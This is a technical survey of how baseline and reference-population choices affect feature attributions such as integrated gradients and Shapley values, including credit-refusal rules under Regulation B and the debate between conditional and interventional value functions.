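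Some models take a whole field as input, such as the temperature at every point of a surface. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) uses a second field as the baseline. It takes the difference between the two predictions at a chosen point and divides it among regions of the input. A region where the two fields are equal gets zero, just as a black pixel does when the baseline is a black image.

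### Tests of competing baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues looked for an image baseline without the constant-colour problem. They applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and tried four alternatives:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the valid value farthest from its own. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range. But the baseline is a kind of negative of the photograph, so it contains a lot of information about it and hardly represents absence. Two almost identical mid-grey pixels can also get opposite baselines, one black and one white.
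- The blurred baseline removes detail in a way that people readily understand as missing information. It favours edges and texture, because blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours.
- The uniform baseline is random noise over the whole valid range. Some pixels will match their baseline by chance. In a grey image of 90,000 pixels, around 1,800 would lie within 1% of the range.
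- The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the photograph itself, and the user has to choose how much.

They also averaged the attributions over many baselines drawn from the noise distributions or from the training images, which reduces the chance matches.

To compare the results, they took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, ranked the pixels by contribution and replaced the highest-ranked ones with either a mean value or a blurred version. If the ranking is good, the logit of the correct class should fall quickly. The training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring them. In a second test, they replaced a box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines then performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of random noise, perhaps because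 the object is usually in the middle of a photograph.

These tests can't establish which baseline is right. A blurred baseline credits pixels whose blurring changes the output, which is close to what the blurring test measures. The altered photographs are also unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the logit may come from their strangeness rather than the loss of important pixels. Users can't choose by eye either. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after encoding the correct answer in the brightness of the top-left corner. A simple edge detector produced the more convincing picture because it outlined the digit, but the network relied heavily on the corner. They didn't name a best baseline.

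*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) reached a similar conclusion for tabular data. It classifies the baselines in use and reports that the choice can greatly change the quality of the attributions, and that no method was best in every case.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proposes learning the baseline values instead of choosing them. On census data, the baseline values of an existing method, SAGE, gave a capital gain of zero a large positive contribution to the prediction that a person earned over $50,000 a year. The paper counts this as an abnormal explanation, but that judgement assumes the model behaves sensibly. If the model's output falls over part of the range of capital gains, a gain of zero really can raise the prediction above its value at the baseline. This objection doesn't apply to a test on handwritten digits, which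 used a decision tree built so that its structure gives the correct Shapley values. The learned baselines came closer to those values than the other baselines did.

### The demand for a neutral prediction

Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers in 2017 to check that the output at the baseline is near zero. A reader can then treat the contributions as a division of the prediction itself. For example, if the baseline output is 0.02 and the prediction is 0.90, the contributions sum to 0.88, which is nearly the whole prediction. With a baseline output of 0.40, they would sum to 0.50, and the reader would have to remember that they divide only the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

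"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" adds a second condition, that the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal", because unsuitable inputs can easily produce a near-zero output. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the explanation of an elephant picture would include traces of the microscope and the designed change. A black image and an image of noise both meet the second condition, so users still have to choose between them.

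Whether a model's output at the baseline is near zero also depends on the output scale. The classifier from the previous section, with log-odds z = −4 + 4a + 2b, has a near-zero probability at the baseline (0, 0) but log-odds of −4.

Izzo and colleagues define a model's neutral output as the threshold at which the user's decision changes. For a lender who rejects applicants with a default probability above 0.2, the neutral output is 0.2, or −1.39 in log-odds. The attribution then explains why an applicant falls above or below that threshold.

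But more than one input can be neutral. If the neutral probability in the same classifier is ½, the log-odds at the baseline are zero, so the baseline must satisfy 4a' + 2b' = 4. The explained input is again (1, 1), where the log-odds are 2.

| Baseline | Log-odds at the baseline | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (⅔, ⅔) | 0 | 1⅓ | ⅔ |
| (½, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
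| (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | −2 |

All four baselines are exactly neutral, as are infinitely many other points on the same line. The choice among them changes which feature matters and even the sign of b's contribution, although this model is linear on the log-odds scale.

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice to a single number, p. They set each feature that raises the output to percentile p of its own distribution and each feature that lowers it to percentile 100 − p, so increasing p moves every feature in the direction that raises the output. For a model with a single layer, p = 0 gives the lowest output and p = 100 the highest. If the output changes continuously with p, some p must give the neutral value. In the example, if a and b are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 66.7 and the baseline is (⅔, ⅔). If b is instead spread evenly between 0 and 2, then p = 50 and the baseline is (½,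 1), which gives b no attribution. The rule selects a baseline here, but the baseline depends on the population as well as on the model.

For networks with several layers, their method works backwards from the output and finds a separate baseline for each of many single-layer pieces. This leaves the user without a single input to inspect, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

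They compared their neutral baseline with zeros, the means, the maximum-distance baseline and an average over the data, using 100 synthetic datasets and a set of credit-card records. As they removed features, the absolute log-odds fell steadily to zero only with the neutral baseline. If removal means substituting baseline values, the log-odds must end at zero, because the neutral baseline is chosen to have log-odds of zero. In a second test, they replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much performance fell. The average over the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline on the credit-card records.

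*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies only the neutral prediction, a uniform distribution over the classes, and uses a procedure to find the baseline input. The procedure alters the image being explained in small steps to move the predicted probabilities towards uniform, and adds up the gradients along the way. The contributions sum to the target logit for the original image minus the target logit for the final image.

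So the procedure still uses a baseline input, but it produces a different one for each image. It may stop before reaching the uniform distribution, and where it stops depends on the step-size limits and a smoothing term. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge both points. They also note that the reference need not be neutral, since a user could choose a distribution that favours another class or one that gives a tie between two classes.

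They tested FRInGe on six ImageNet classifiers. One measure was how closely the size of the contributions matched the change in the model's confidence as a blurred image was restored. On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.443. Compared with ten existing methods, FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks. These results do not isolate the effect of the neutral reference, because FRInGe also changes the path, and versions without the smoothing term did worse. On the measures that mainly test the ranking of pixels, the leading existing method gradually blurs the image. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that it may have benefited because the test also uses blurring, the same problem that affected the 2020 comparison.

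Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the near-zero rule altogether. Their main example is DETR, a network that detects objects in an image and returns a class score and box coordinates for each. DETR still returns boxes and scores when given a completely black image. A coordinate of zero is the edge of the image, so it isn't neutral, and finding an image that produces it would be extremely hard. They attribute the apparent success of the 2017 rule to classifiers that use softmax, which pushes most class probabilities towards zero.

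They propose choosing a baseline input without requiring it to produce a particular output. The attribution then explains the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, so the user may compare any two images. To explain a hidden layer, they run the baseline image through the earlier layers and use the result as that layer's baseline. A hidden layer filled with zeros may not correspond to any identifiable image.

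This is a sound general rule, since completeness holds for every baseline, whether or not the model's output there is zero. Cui and Fan's case for black as the default is weaker. They argue that people and models both read pixel values relative to zero, but black is zero only by convention. A format that stored darkness instead of brightness would put zero at white.

### A real case as the baseline

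A person refused a loan usually wants to know what they could change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features nobody can change, such as age, so that only the other features can receive nonzero attributions.

Suppose a lender's score is 6 + 2d − 3y + 2dy, where d is 1 for an applicant with a high-school diploma and y is 1 for one under 25. The lender approves applicants who score 5 or more. An applicant under 25 without a diploma scores 3. Each baseline below is an applicant the lender would approve.

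| Baseline applicant | Score | Contribution of diploma | Contribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diploma, 25 or over | 8 | −3 | −2 |
| Diploma, under 25 | 7 | −4 | 0 |
| No diploma, 25 or over | 6 | 0 | −3 |

The second row is the useful one for the applicant. With a diploma and no other change, the score would rise by 4, from 3 to 7, and the lender would approve the loan. The first row understates this gain because it averages the diploma's effect on younger and older applicants. When the baseline differs from the applicant in several changeable features, the user again has to divide the difference among those features, and a feature's contribution may not equal the gain from changing that feature alone.

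The second row would mislead a regulator who suspects age discrimination. It attributes zero to age because the two applicants are in the same age group, even though the model subtracts points for being under 25. The third row is the relevant one for the regulator because it compares applicants who differ only in age. A lender could hide its use of age by always choosing baselines from the applicant's age group, so anyone who publishes an attribution should publish the baseline with it.

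### Is dependence on the baseline a defect?

Martino and Tschiatschek list sensitivity to the baseline among the weaknesses of integrated gradients, and much of the work on neutral and learned baselines is meant to remove it. Sundararajan and Najmi call the baseline "useful flexibility", although they concede that users must work to choose one and to understand how the explanation depends on it. Higgs and colleagues also count an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes clear which question the explanation answers.

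The loan example supports the second view. Its three attributions differ because they answer different questions, and a method that gave the same answer to all three would be wrong for at least two of them. The image experiments support the first view. Someone who wants to know what a classifier found in a photograph has one question, and black, noise and blur baselines are all attempts to represent the absence of the object. If they give different maps, the user has no principled way to choose between them, and the disagreement shows that "absence" is poorly defined for an image.

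Dependence on the baseline is therefore a problem mainly when the question doesn't determine the comparison. A user can then compute the attribution with several equally suitable baselines and rely only on the contributions that stay similar. Alternatively, as Sundararajan and Najmi suggest, the user can draw many baselines from a distribution and average the results.

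## Using a population as the baseline

For Shapley values, averaging the contributions over many baselines gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs first, as Merrick and Taly show in *The Explanation Game* (2019). With a reference population, the value function is

v(S) = E[f(xS; RN∖S)]

where R is a randomly chosen member of the population, which supplies the values of the absent features, and E is the mean over all members. This v is an average of single-baseline value functions. Because the Shapley value is linear in v, its contributions are the average of the single-baseline contributions.

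When S is empty, every feature comes from the population, so the base value is the population's mean prediction. A feature that the model doesn't use gets zero, because it gets zero with each member as the baseline. The conditional value function averages over the absent features' distribution given the values of the present ones, so neither the averaging result nor this guarantee applies to it.

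### The average prediction and the prediction at the average

Suppose f = ab, the explained input is (1, 1), and the population is half (0, 0) and half (1, 1). Each feature contributes 0.5 when the baseline is (0, 0) and 0 when it is (1, 1), so its average contribution is 0.25. The base value is the mean of f over the population, which is the mean of 0 and 1, or 0.5.

At the mean input (½, ½), the output is only 0.25, so using that input as a single baseline leaves 0.75 to divide instead of 0.5. Quantitative Input Influence uses another set of baselines, drawing each absent feature independently of the others. All four combinations of 0 and 1 are then equally likely, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the population.

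| Baselines | Base value | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the population | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The mean input | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Each feature drawn independently | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The last two rows agree because ab is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. The difference between 0.5 and 0.25 is the covariance of a and b, which are always high or low together in this population.

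A curved model's output at the mean input can differ from its mean output even when the features are independent. Hentschel uses the model (x1 − 1)² + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The output at the mean input is 1, but the mean output is 2, because the variance of x1 adds 1 to the average of the squared term.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this kind of attribution as an answer to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" and warns that there may be no input whose output is E(f(x)). This is true of ab here, since the average output is 0.5 but every member of the population has an output of 0 or 1.

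The make-up of the population also affects how the difference is divided. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends an applicant to a removals company only if the applicant is male and a good lifter, so its output is again the product of two features. In their population, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, the base value is 0.5, lifting contributes 0.45 and being male contributes 0.05. If all four combinations were equally common, each feature would contribute 0.375.

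Merrick and Taly treat the unequal split as an artefact of the population, since the model uses both features in the same way. The split is still accurate as a comparison with the other applicants. Nine in ten of them are also male, so his sex seldom distinguishes him. But someone checking for discrimination could read 0.05 as a sign that sex hardly matters, even though the model rejects every woman.

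### Choosing whom to compare with

In the loan example from the previous section, the score was 6 + 2d − 3y + 2dy, where d is 1 for applicants with a diploma and y is 1 for applicants under 25; both are otherwise 0. The lender approved scores of 5 or more. The applicant was under 25, had no diploma and scored 3. Suppose 40% of applicants have a diploma and are 25 or over, and the other three combinations of diploma and age group make up 20% each.

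| Population | Mean score | Contribution of diploma | Contribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 6.4 | −2 | −1.4 |
| Approved applicants | 7.25 | −2.5 | −1.75 |
| Applicants under 25 | 5 | −2 | 0 |

Each of the three rows adds up to 3. The lender rejects only applicants with the same two features as this one, and comparing her with them gives zero for both contributions. Leaving them out therefore makes both contributions a quarter larger. Restricting the population to people under 25 removes age from the explanation.

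*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes that a person who asks for an explanation already has in mind an alternative outcome and a set of features to hold fixed, such as those nobody can change. Together these narrow the baseline population. A user who wants to compare an applicant with "people like this one" has to decide which features make people similar, because each feature that matches exactly gets an attribution of zero.

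Merrick and Taly tried two populations as baselines for a five-feature model of loan defaults, trained on data from the lender Lending Club. They explained the model's score of 0.28 for a high-income borrower, whom the model would reject under a threshold that accepts 15% of applications.

| Population | Mean score | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
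|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Both rows add up to 0.28, apart from rounding, and recently opened accounts contribute the most in both. The borrower's credit score, income and debt ratio appear to contribute nothing when the borrower is compared with all applications, but they account for 0.07 of the difference when the comparison is with accepted ones. Most applications in the larger population were rejected, and comparing with those doesn't help a borrower who asks why others got a loan.

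### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use a scoring system to select these reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. The lender can take that average over all applicants, or over applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that gives "substantially similar" results to either.

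For a scorecard, which simply adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are the contributions with their signs reversed. If sj(xj) is the number of points for factor j, then

φj = sj(xj) − E[sj(Rj)]

and the two methods differ only in the population from which R comes. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for credit history.

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for history | Shortfall in income | Shortfall in history |
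|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 27 | 34 | 17 | 14 |
| Applicants who just passed | 18 | 38 | 8 | 18 |

Income is the main reason in one row and credit history in the other, and the commentary allows both. When there are more factors, the choice of group can determine which ones the letter lists, because the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

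Applicants who just passed are a narrower group than the accepted applications in the Lending Club example. When a student asks why an essay got a B+, Merrick and Taly similarly recommend comparing it with the essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with the whole class.

A model with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so a lender can't apply the two methods directly. Shapley contributions against the same groups are a natural extension, but the commentary doesn't mention them and sets no test for what counts as substantially similar. It does forbid lenders from omitting a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. A lender that compared young applicants only with one another would risk omitting age when it was such a reason.

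The comment kept this wording after the CFPB's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendments concern liability for policies with unequal effects, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reported in November that the amended regulation was in force while two organisations challenged those changes in court.

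### Expected gradients and weighted baselines

Integrated gradients can also take a population as the baseline. Expected gradients, a method from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2021), averages the integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data:

φi = E[(xi − x'i) × ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xi]

Here x' is a random baseline and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In practice, the user draws a baseline, picks a random point on the straight line from it to the explained input, computes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline in each feature, and repeats.

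For ab at (1, 1), a draw of the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature a contribution of α, which averages ½, and a draw of (1, 1) gives each feature 0. With the half-and-half population, each feature's average contribution is again 0.25. This shortcut satisfies completeness only on average. A single draw of (0, 0) gives contributions that sum to 2α instead of 1, so the total from a small number of draws can be wrong.

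Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object that expected gradients counts good and bad baselines equally, and propose weighting each baseline by how well it suits the input being explained. For each baseline, they compute the integrated gradients and find the smallest number of top-ranked features they must mask for the output to fall to a set fraction of its original value. The baseline's weight is inversely proportional to that number. They report improvements of 10–35% over expected gradients on their main metrics.

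The weights affect what the prediction is compared with, as well as the quality of the ranking. Suppose one baseline requires masking 10 features and has an output of 0.1, and another requires masking 40 and has an output of 0.5. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the base value is 0.18 instead of the plain average of 0.30. Another input would have different weights and therefore a different base value, which makes contributions hard to compare between inputs.

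The fitness measure also depends on how features are masked. Tran and colleagues set a masked feature to zero or a neutral value, so the user still has to decide what value represents absence. Their fast search for the number of features assumes that the output keeps falling as more features are masked, which need not hold when some features lower the output. Any evaluation that removes the top-ranked features will favour baselines that were selected for doing well on that kind of test.

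### Populations with neutral predictions

Hentschel selects baselines by their predictions. He starts by asking why the model returned f(x) instead of a neutral output, and for a regression model he takes the mean prediction as neutral. Using the whole population as the baseline already gives that mean as the base value, but it does so by averaging predictions that may be far above or far below the mean. Hentschel would use only real inputs whose individual predictions are close to neutral.

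In the version for Shapley values, the user takes a fixed number of training examples with predictions nearest the neutral value, then shifts the selection slightly up or down until its average prediction is as close to neutral as possible. Existing SHAP software can use the resulting list without modification. For integrated gradients, *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) gives more weight to examples with predictions nearer the neutral value and adjusts the weights until the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral.

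The model (x1 − 1)² + x2 shows the difference. It has no interactions, so each contribution is the feature's own term minus that term's average over the baselines. For the input (0, 0), where the output is 1:

| Baselines | Base value | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole population | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Neutral population | 2 | −0.56 | −0.44 |

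The whole-population and neutral baselines both give a fall from 2 to 1 but divide it differently between the features. Neutral inputs, those with an output of 2, have an average x2 of 0.44, so an x2 of 0 is low among them. Hentschel regards this as genuine structure in how the model departs from neutrality. But many readers would expect x2 to contribute zero, because it is exactly at its population mean and the model merely adds it. The two features are independent in the data, but selecting inputs with an output of 2 makes them dependent, because x2 must then equal 2 − (x1 − 1)². The contribution of x2 therefore depends on how the model uses x1.

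The construction rests on several assumptions:

- The mean prediction has to be the right point of comparison. Hentschel accepts that other questions need other populations, such as accepted applications for a rejected borrower, or girls for a girl's predicted adult height.
- The data must contain enough inputs near the neutral value. In the population for ab, the mean prediction is 0.5 and every member has an output of 0 or 1, so the selection has to widen until it takes in both kinds of member, and the result is the ordinary average. Hentschel advises users to report how many baselines they kept and how far their average is from neutral.
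- The number of classes should be modest. With K classes, a baseline has to be neutral on K − 1 scores at once, and few inputs may qualify.
- Neutral baselines don't make the mixed inputs realistic. The value function still combines some features of the explained input with others from a baseline.

Hentschel's two papers define neutral differently for classifiers. The paper on Shapley values uses the mean of the centred logits, while the paper on integrated gradients uses the logits that correspond to the overall class probabilities. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, where the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability, the first definition gives neutral log-odds of 2 and the second gives 1.05. A user would therefore select different baselines for the same model depending on which definition they used.

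### How many baselines

Running the model against the whole population takes more compute than most users have, so they draw a sample. The base value is then a sample mean, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the predictions divided by the square root of the number of baselines. In Hentschel's regression example, the predictions have a variance of 7, so with 100 baselines the standard error is about 0.26. One of his samples of 100 had a mean prediction of 2.17, compared with the population mean of 2. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 70,000 baselines.

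Checking the sum of exactly computed contributions can't detect this error, because they add up to the prediction minus the sample's own mean, whatever that mean is.

The contributions vary from sample to sample too. Merrick and Taly estimate their uncertainty by computing an attribution against each of N baselines separately. The 95% confidence interval for a feature's mean contribution is

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the N contributions)/√N

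They applied it to a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, for an hour with a prediction of 210. With 100 baselines, the hour of day contributed −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, and whether the day was a working day contributed 8, with an interval from −1 to 12. Both intervals included zero, so the sign of each contribution was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day. The interval for the hour became ten times narrower, which requires about a hundred times as many baselines.

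Hentschel measured the same instability on images. He trained a network on small pictures of handwritten digits. He then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 training images each, keeping the network and the explained images fixed. The contributions differed between samples by about 10% of their typical size. On average, two samples agreed on 92% of the ten most important pixels.

A neutral population can reduce the number of baselines needed, because the model's outputs for its members are more alike. In the regression example, expected gradients needs 3.8 times as many random baselines over the whole population as over the neutral one for the same precision. Hentschel's fixed selection for Shapley values gives identical results every time because it involves no random draw, but this isn't evidence that the results are right. A single black image was just as stable in the digit experiment, even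 though the model's prediction for it was the furthest from neutral of all the baselines he tried. The fixed selection would also change with a new training sample or a refitted model.

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP for any model, has no default population, so the user must supply one. Hentschel lists the usual choices as the full training set, a random subset of it, and the centres of clusters. Cluster centres save time, but each is an average of several inputs and can have the same problem as the mean input. For the ab population, two clusters have centres (0, 0) and (1, 1) and give the correct result, but a single cluster has its centre at (½, ½) and gives a base value of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

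In 2019, Merrick and Taly noted that the official KernelSHAP code warned users who supplied more than 100 baselines. In the bicycle example, 100 baselines would have been too few to determine the direction of either effect. Hentschel had to switch off a default setting that fits a sparse set of contributions separately for each class. Under this setting, a feature's contributions to the centred logits no longer sum to zero across the classes.

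### What the average hides

The mean contribution can mislead even when a large sample makes it precise. In the bicycle example, the hour of day had a mean contribution of only 3, against 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest contribution in absolute value in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Some baselines came from busier times of day and others from quieter ones, so large positive and negative contributions cancelled. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the individual contributions, for example the variance or the interquartile range, before relying on the mean.

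They also sorted baselines into clusters according to the attributions they produced. In one case, a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning over $50,000 a year. Averaged over the whole population of baselines, education contributed −0.01. About 55% of the baselines resembled this person and produced almost no attribution for any feature. Education contributed +0.08 in a cluster with 28% of the baselines, and −0.47 in a cluster with 2%, where the mean prediction was 0.67.

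Capital gains are zero for this person and for over 90% of the people in the data, and their mean contribution was −0.03. In a cluster with 4% of the baselines and a mean prediction of 0.99, their mean contribution was −0.70. Drawing baselines with every feature value equally likely has the opposite fault. Nearly all the baselines then have a capital gain, so this person is compared with people who are very rare in the data, and capital gains contribute −0.79, almost the whole difference between this person's prediction and the mean baseline prediction.

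## Replacing absent features that are correlated with present ones

When the baseline is a reference population, an absent feature takes its value from a random member, whatever the present features are. If the present feature is a height of 195 cm, the absent weight may come from someone who is 150 cm tall. The alternative is to draw the weight only from people who are 195 cm tall. When features are correlated, the two procedures can give very different contributions, and researchers disagree about which to use.

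### The two value functions

The interventional value function is the one from the previous section:

v(S) = E[f(xS; RN∖S)]

The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(R) | RS = xS]

R is a random member of the population, and the vertical bar means "given that". The conditional version averages the model's output over only the members whose values for the features in S match the explained input. The two functions agree when S is empty and when it contains every feature, so the total to divide is the same, but they can differ for any other S.

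If the features take a finite number of values, both functions are weighted sums of f(xS; r) over the possible values r of the absent features. The interventional weights are P(RN∖S = r), and the conditional weights are P(RN∖S = r | RS = xS). When the features are independent, the two sets of weights are the same, so both functions give the same contributions.

Sarpong and Commey add that the two versions give different Shapley values in all other cases, which is too strong. Suppose f = ab is explained at (1, 1), with half the population at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). When only feature a is present, the interventional value is 0.5 and the conditional value is 1, but both versions give each feature a Shapley value of 0.25.

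Conditional contributions usually share credit between correlated features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a linear model, f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, whose features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the interventional contributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected value of x3 from 0 to ρ, so x2 gets some of the credit for x3, and vice versa. The conditional contributions are therefore 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At ρ = 0.8, they are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

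Some papers call the interventional version marginal or off-manifold, and the conditional version observational or on-manifold. These labels are easy to mix up. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which compares the two versions on four prediction tasks from US census data, lists Aas and colleagues as supporters of the interventional version and Sundararajan and Najmi as supporters of the observational one, but each group argues for the version attributed to the other.

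### What SHAP defines and what it computes

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function. Because it is hard to compute, they proposed two simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, the conditional function equals the interventional one. If the model is also linear, the user can set the absent features to their means and run the model once. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose method, assumes only independence and draws the absent features from the data, so it computes the interventional function instead of the conditional one used in the definition.

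To remove this mismatch, Aas and colleagues looked for better ways to compute the quantity as defined. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) instead rejects the definition and keeps the existing computation.

### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The main objection to the conditional version is that it can credit features the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, x and y, and the model y²:

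| Share of the population | x | y | y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

When ε is tiny, the mean output is almost exactly 2.5. At the explained input (5, 5), the output is 25, so there are 22.5 units to divide.

| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x only | 2.5 | 25 |
| y only | 25 | 25 |
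| x and y | 25 | 25 |

The interventional version gives 0 to x and 22.5 to y. The conditional version gives 11.25 to each, because every member with x = 5 also has y = 5, so learning x is as informative about the prediction as learning y.

The dummy axiom still holds for the conditional v, because x changes v from 2.5 to 25. But x never changes the model's output, and a reader who sees an attribution of 11.25 for x will probably think it does. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that the model uses a feature its developers had excluded.

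They report that linearity fails too. When y is the only feature listed for the model y², its contribution is 22.5. The model x doesn't use y, so linearity would require y to get 22.5 in the model y² + x as well, but it gets 13.25. This happens because the list of features changes between the explanations. If the user lists both features every time, y gets 11.25 for the model y² and 2 for the model x, which add up to 13.25. Linearity holds for a fixed list of features, but adding an unused feature to the list can change the contributions of the others.

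Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They used a linear model of age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, the conditional version attributed part of the prediction to it, and the other features became relatively less important.

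A feature's conditional contribution can also fall when an increase in the feature raises the output. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is 100x + y, and the population has three equally common members, whose (x, y) values are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional contribution of y falls from about +16.1 at (1, 0) to about −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because the only member with y = 0 has x = 1, so y = 0 indicates a high output. The interventional contribution of y rises from −0.67 to +0.33, the same increase of 1 as in the output.

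### Estimating the conditional version

Matching members of the population to the explained input works badly when few members match. Suppose the explained input is a record in the data that shares no feature value with any other record. As soon as one feature is present, only that record matches, so v changes from the mean prediction to f(x). The first feature in each order gets the entire difference. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features get the same contribution, whatever the model is.

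Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten features and a measure of how far the disease had progressed a year later. Their linear model used only three features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The conditional version also gave nonzero contributions to the seven unused features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make every value unique and all ten contributions equal. They also tried counting two values as a match if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. The two settings gave different contributions, and they found no clear way to choose between them.

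This is a problem with exact matching in a finite sample, and it leaves the definition itself intact. Aas and colleagues offer four ways to estimate how the absent features are distributed, given the present ones:

- Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the training data, then use the standard formula for its conditional distributions.
- Convert each feature to a normal scale using its ranks, apply the same formula there, and convert the results back. This method, a Gaussian copula, suits features that are individually far from normal.
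- Weight each training record by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from the explained input, measured on the present features only.
- Use these weights when at most three features are present, and one of the two normal-based methods otherwise, because close matches become rare as the number of features to match grows.

The results of the weighting method depend strongly on the bandwidth σ. If σ is very large, all records have almost equal weight, and the result is the interventional version. If σ is very small and the explained input is in the training data, only that record has noticeable weight, and all the contributions are equal again. Aas and colleagues choose σ with a statistical criterion or fix it at 0.1.

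In a test on simulated data, with a linear model and three strongly correlated normal features, all the estimators came closer than KernelSHAP to the exact conditional contributions. This test shows how well each method estimates the conditional contributions, but it can't show that they are the better explanation.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, learn the value function directly. They train a second neural network to predict the model's output from the present features alone, with a special value in place of each absent one. Training minimises the squared error, so the network approximates the conditional mean, which has the smallest expected squared error. On a dataset small enough to compute the conditional means exactly, the network's error was 0.0441, against a minimum possible error of 0.0436. The interventional function had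 an error of 0.0634, which was expected to be higher because the conditional mean minimises this measure. Each new model needs a new network. They also tried a generative model of the data, which can be reused to explain many models. Its error was higher than the network's, at 0.0536, and it needed about ten times as many runs of the explained model for the same precision.

### Combinations that never occur

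The interventional version needs no such estimates, but it runs the model on mixtures of two records, and some of these mixtures are impossible. Frye and colleagues show a handwritten digit with many pixels taken from other digits, which looks like nothing in the training data. Training does not ensure sensible outputs for such inputs, and neural networks in particular can return almost anything.

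Suppose two features, a and b, are always equal in the data, with half the population at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The four models below give the same output for every real record. The table shows explanations for the input (1, 1).

| Model | Interventional: a | Interventional: b | Conditional: a | Conditional: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| b | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| (a + b)/2 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
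| 100a − 99b | 50 | −49½ | ¼ | ¼ |

The data can't determine which of these formulas a training run will produce. The interventional contributions depend on the formula, while the conditional ones depend only on the model's outputs for real records. That dependence on the formula doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the four models are different functions that disagree at (1, 0), which never occurs.

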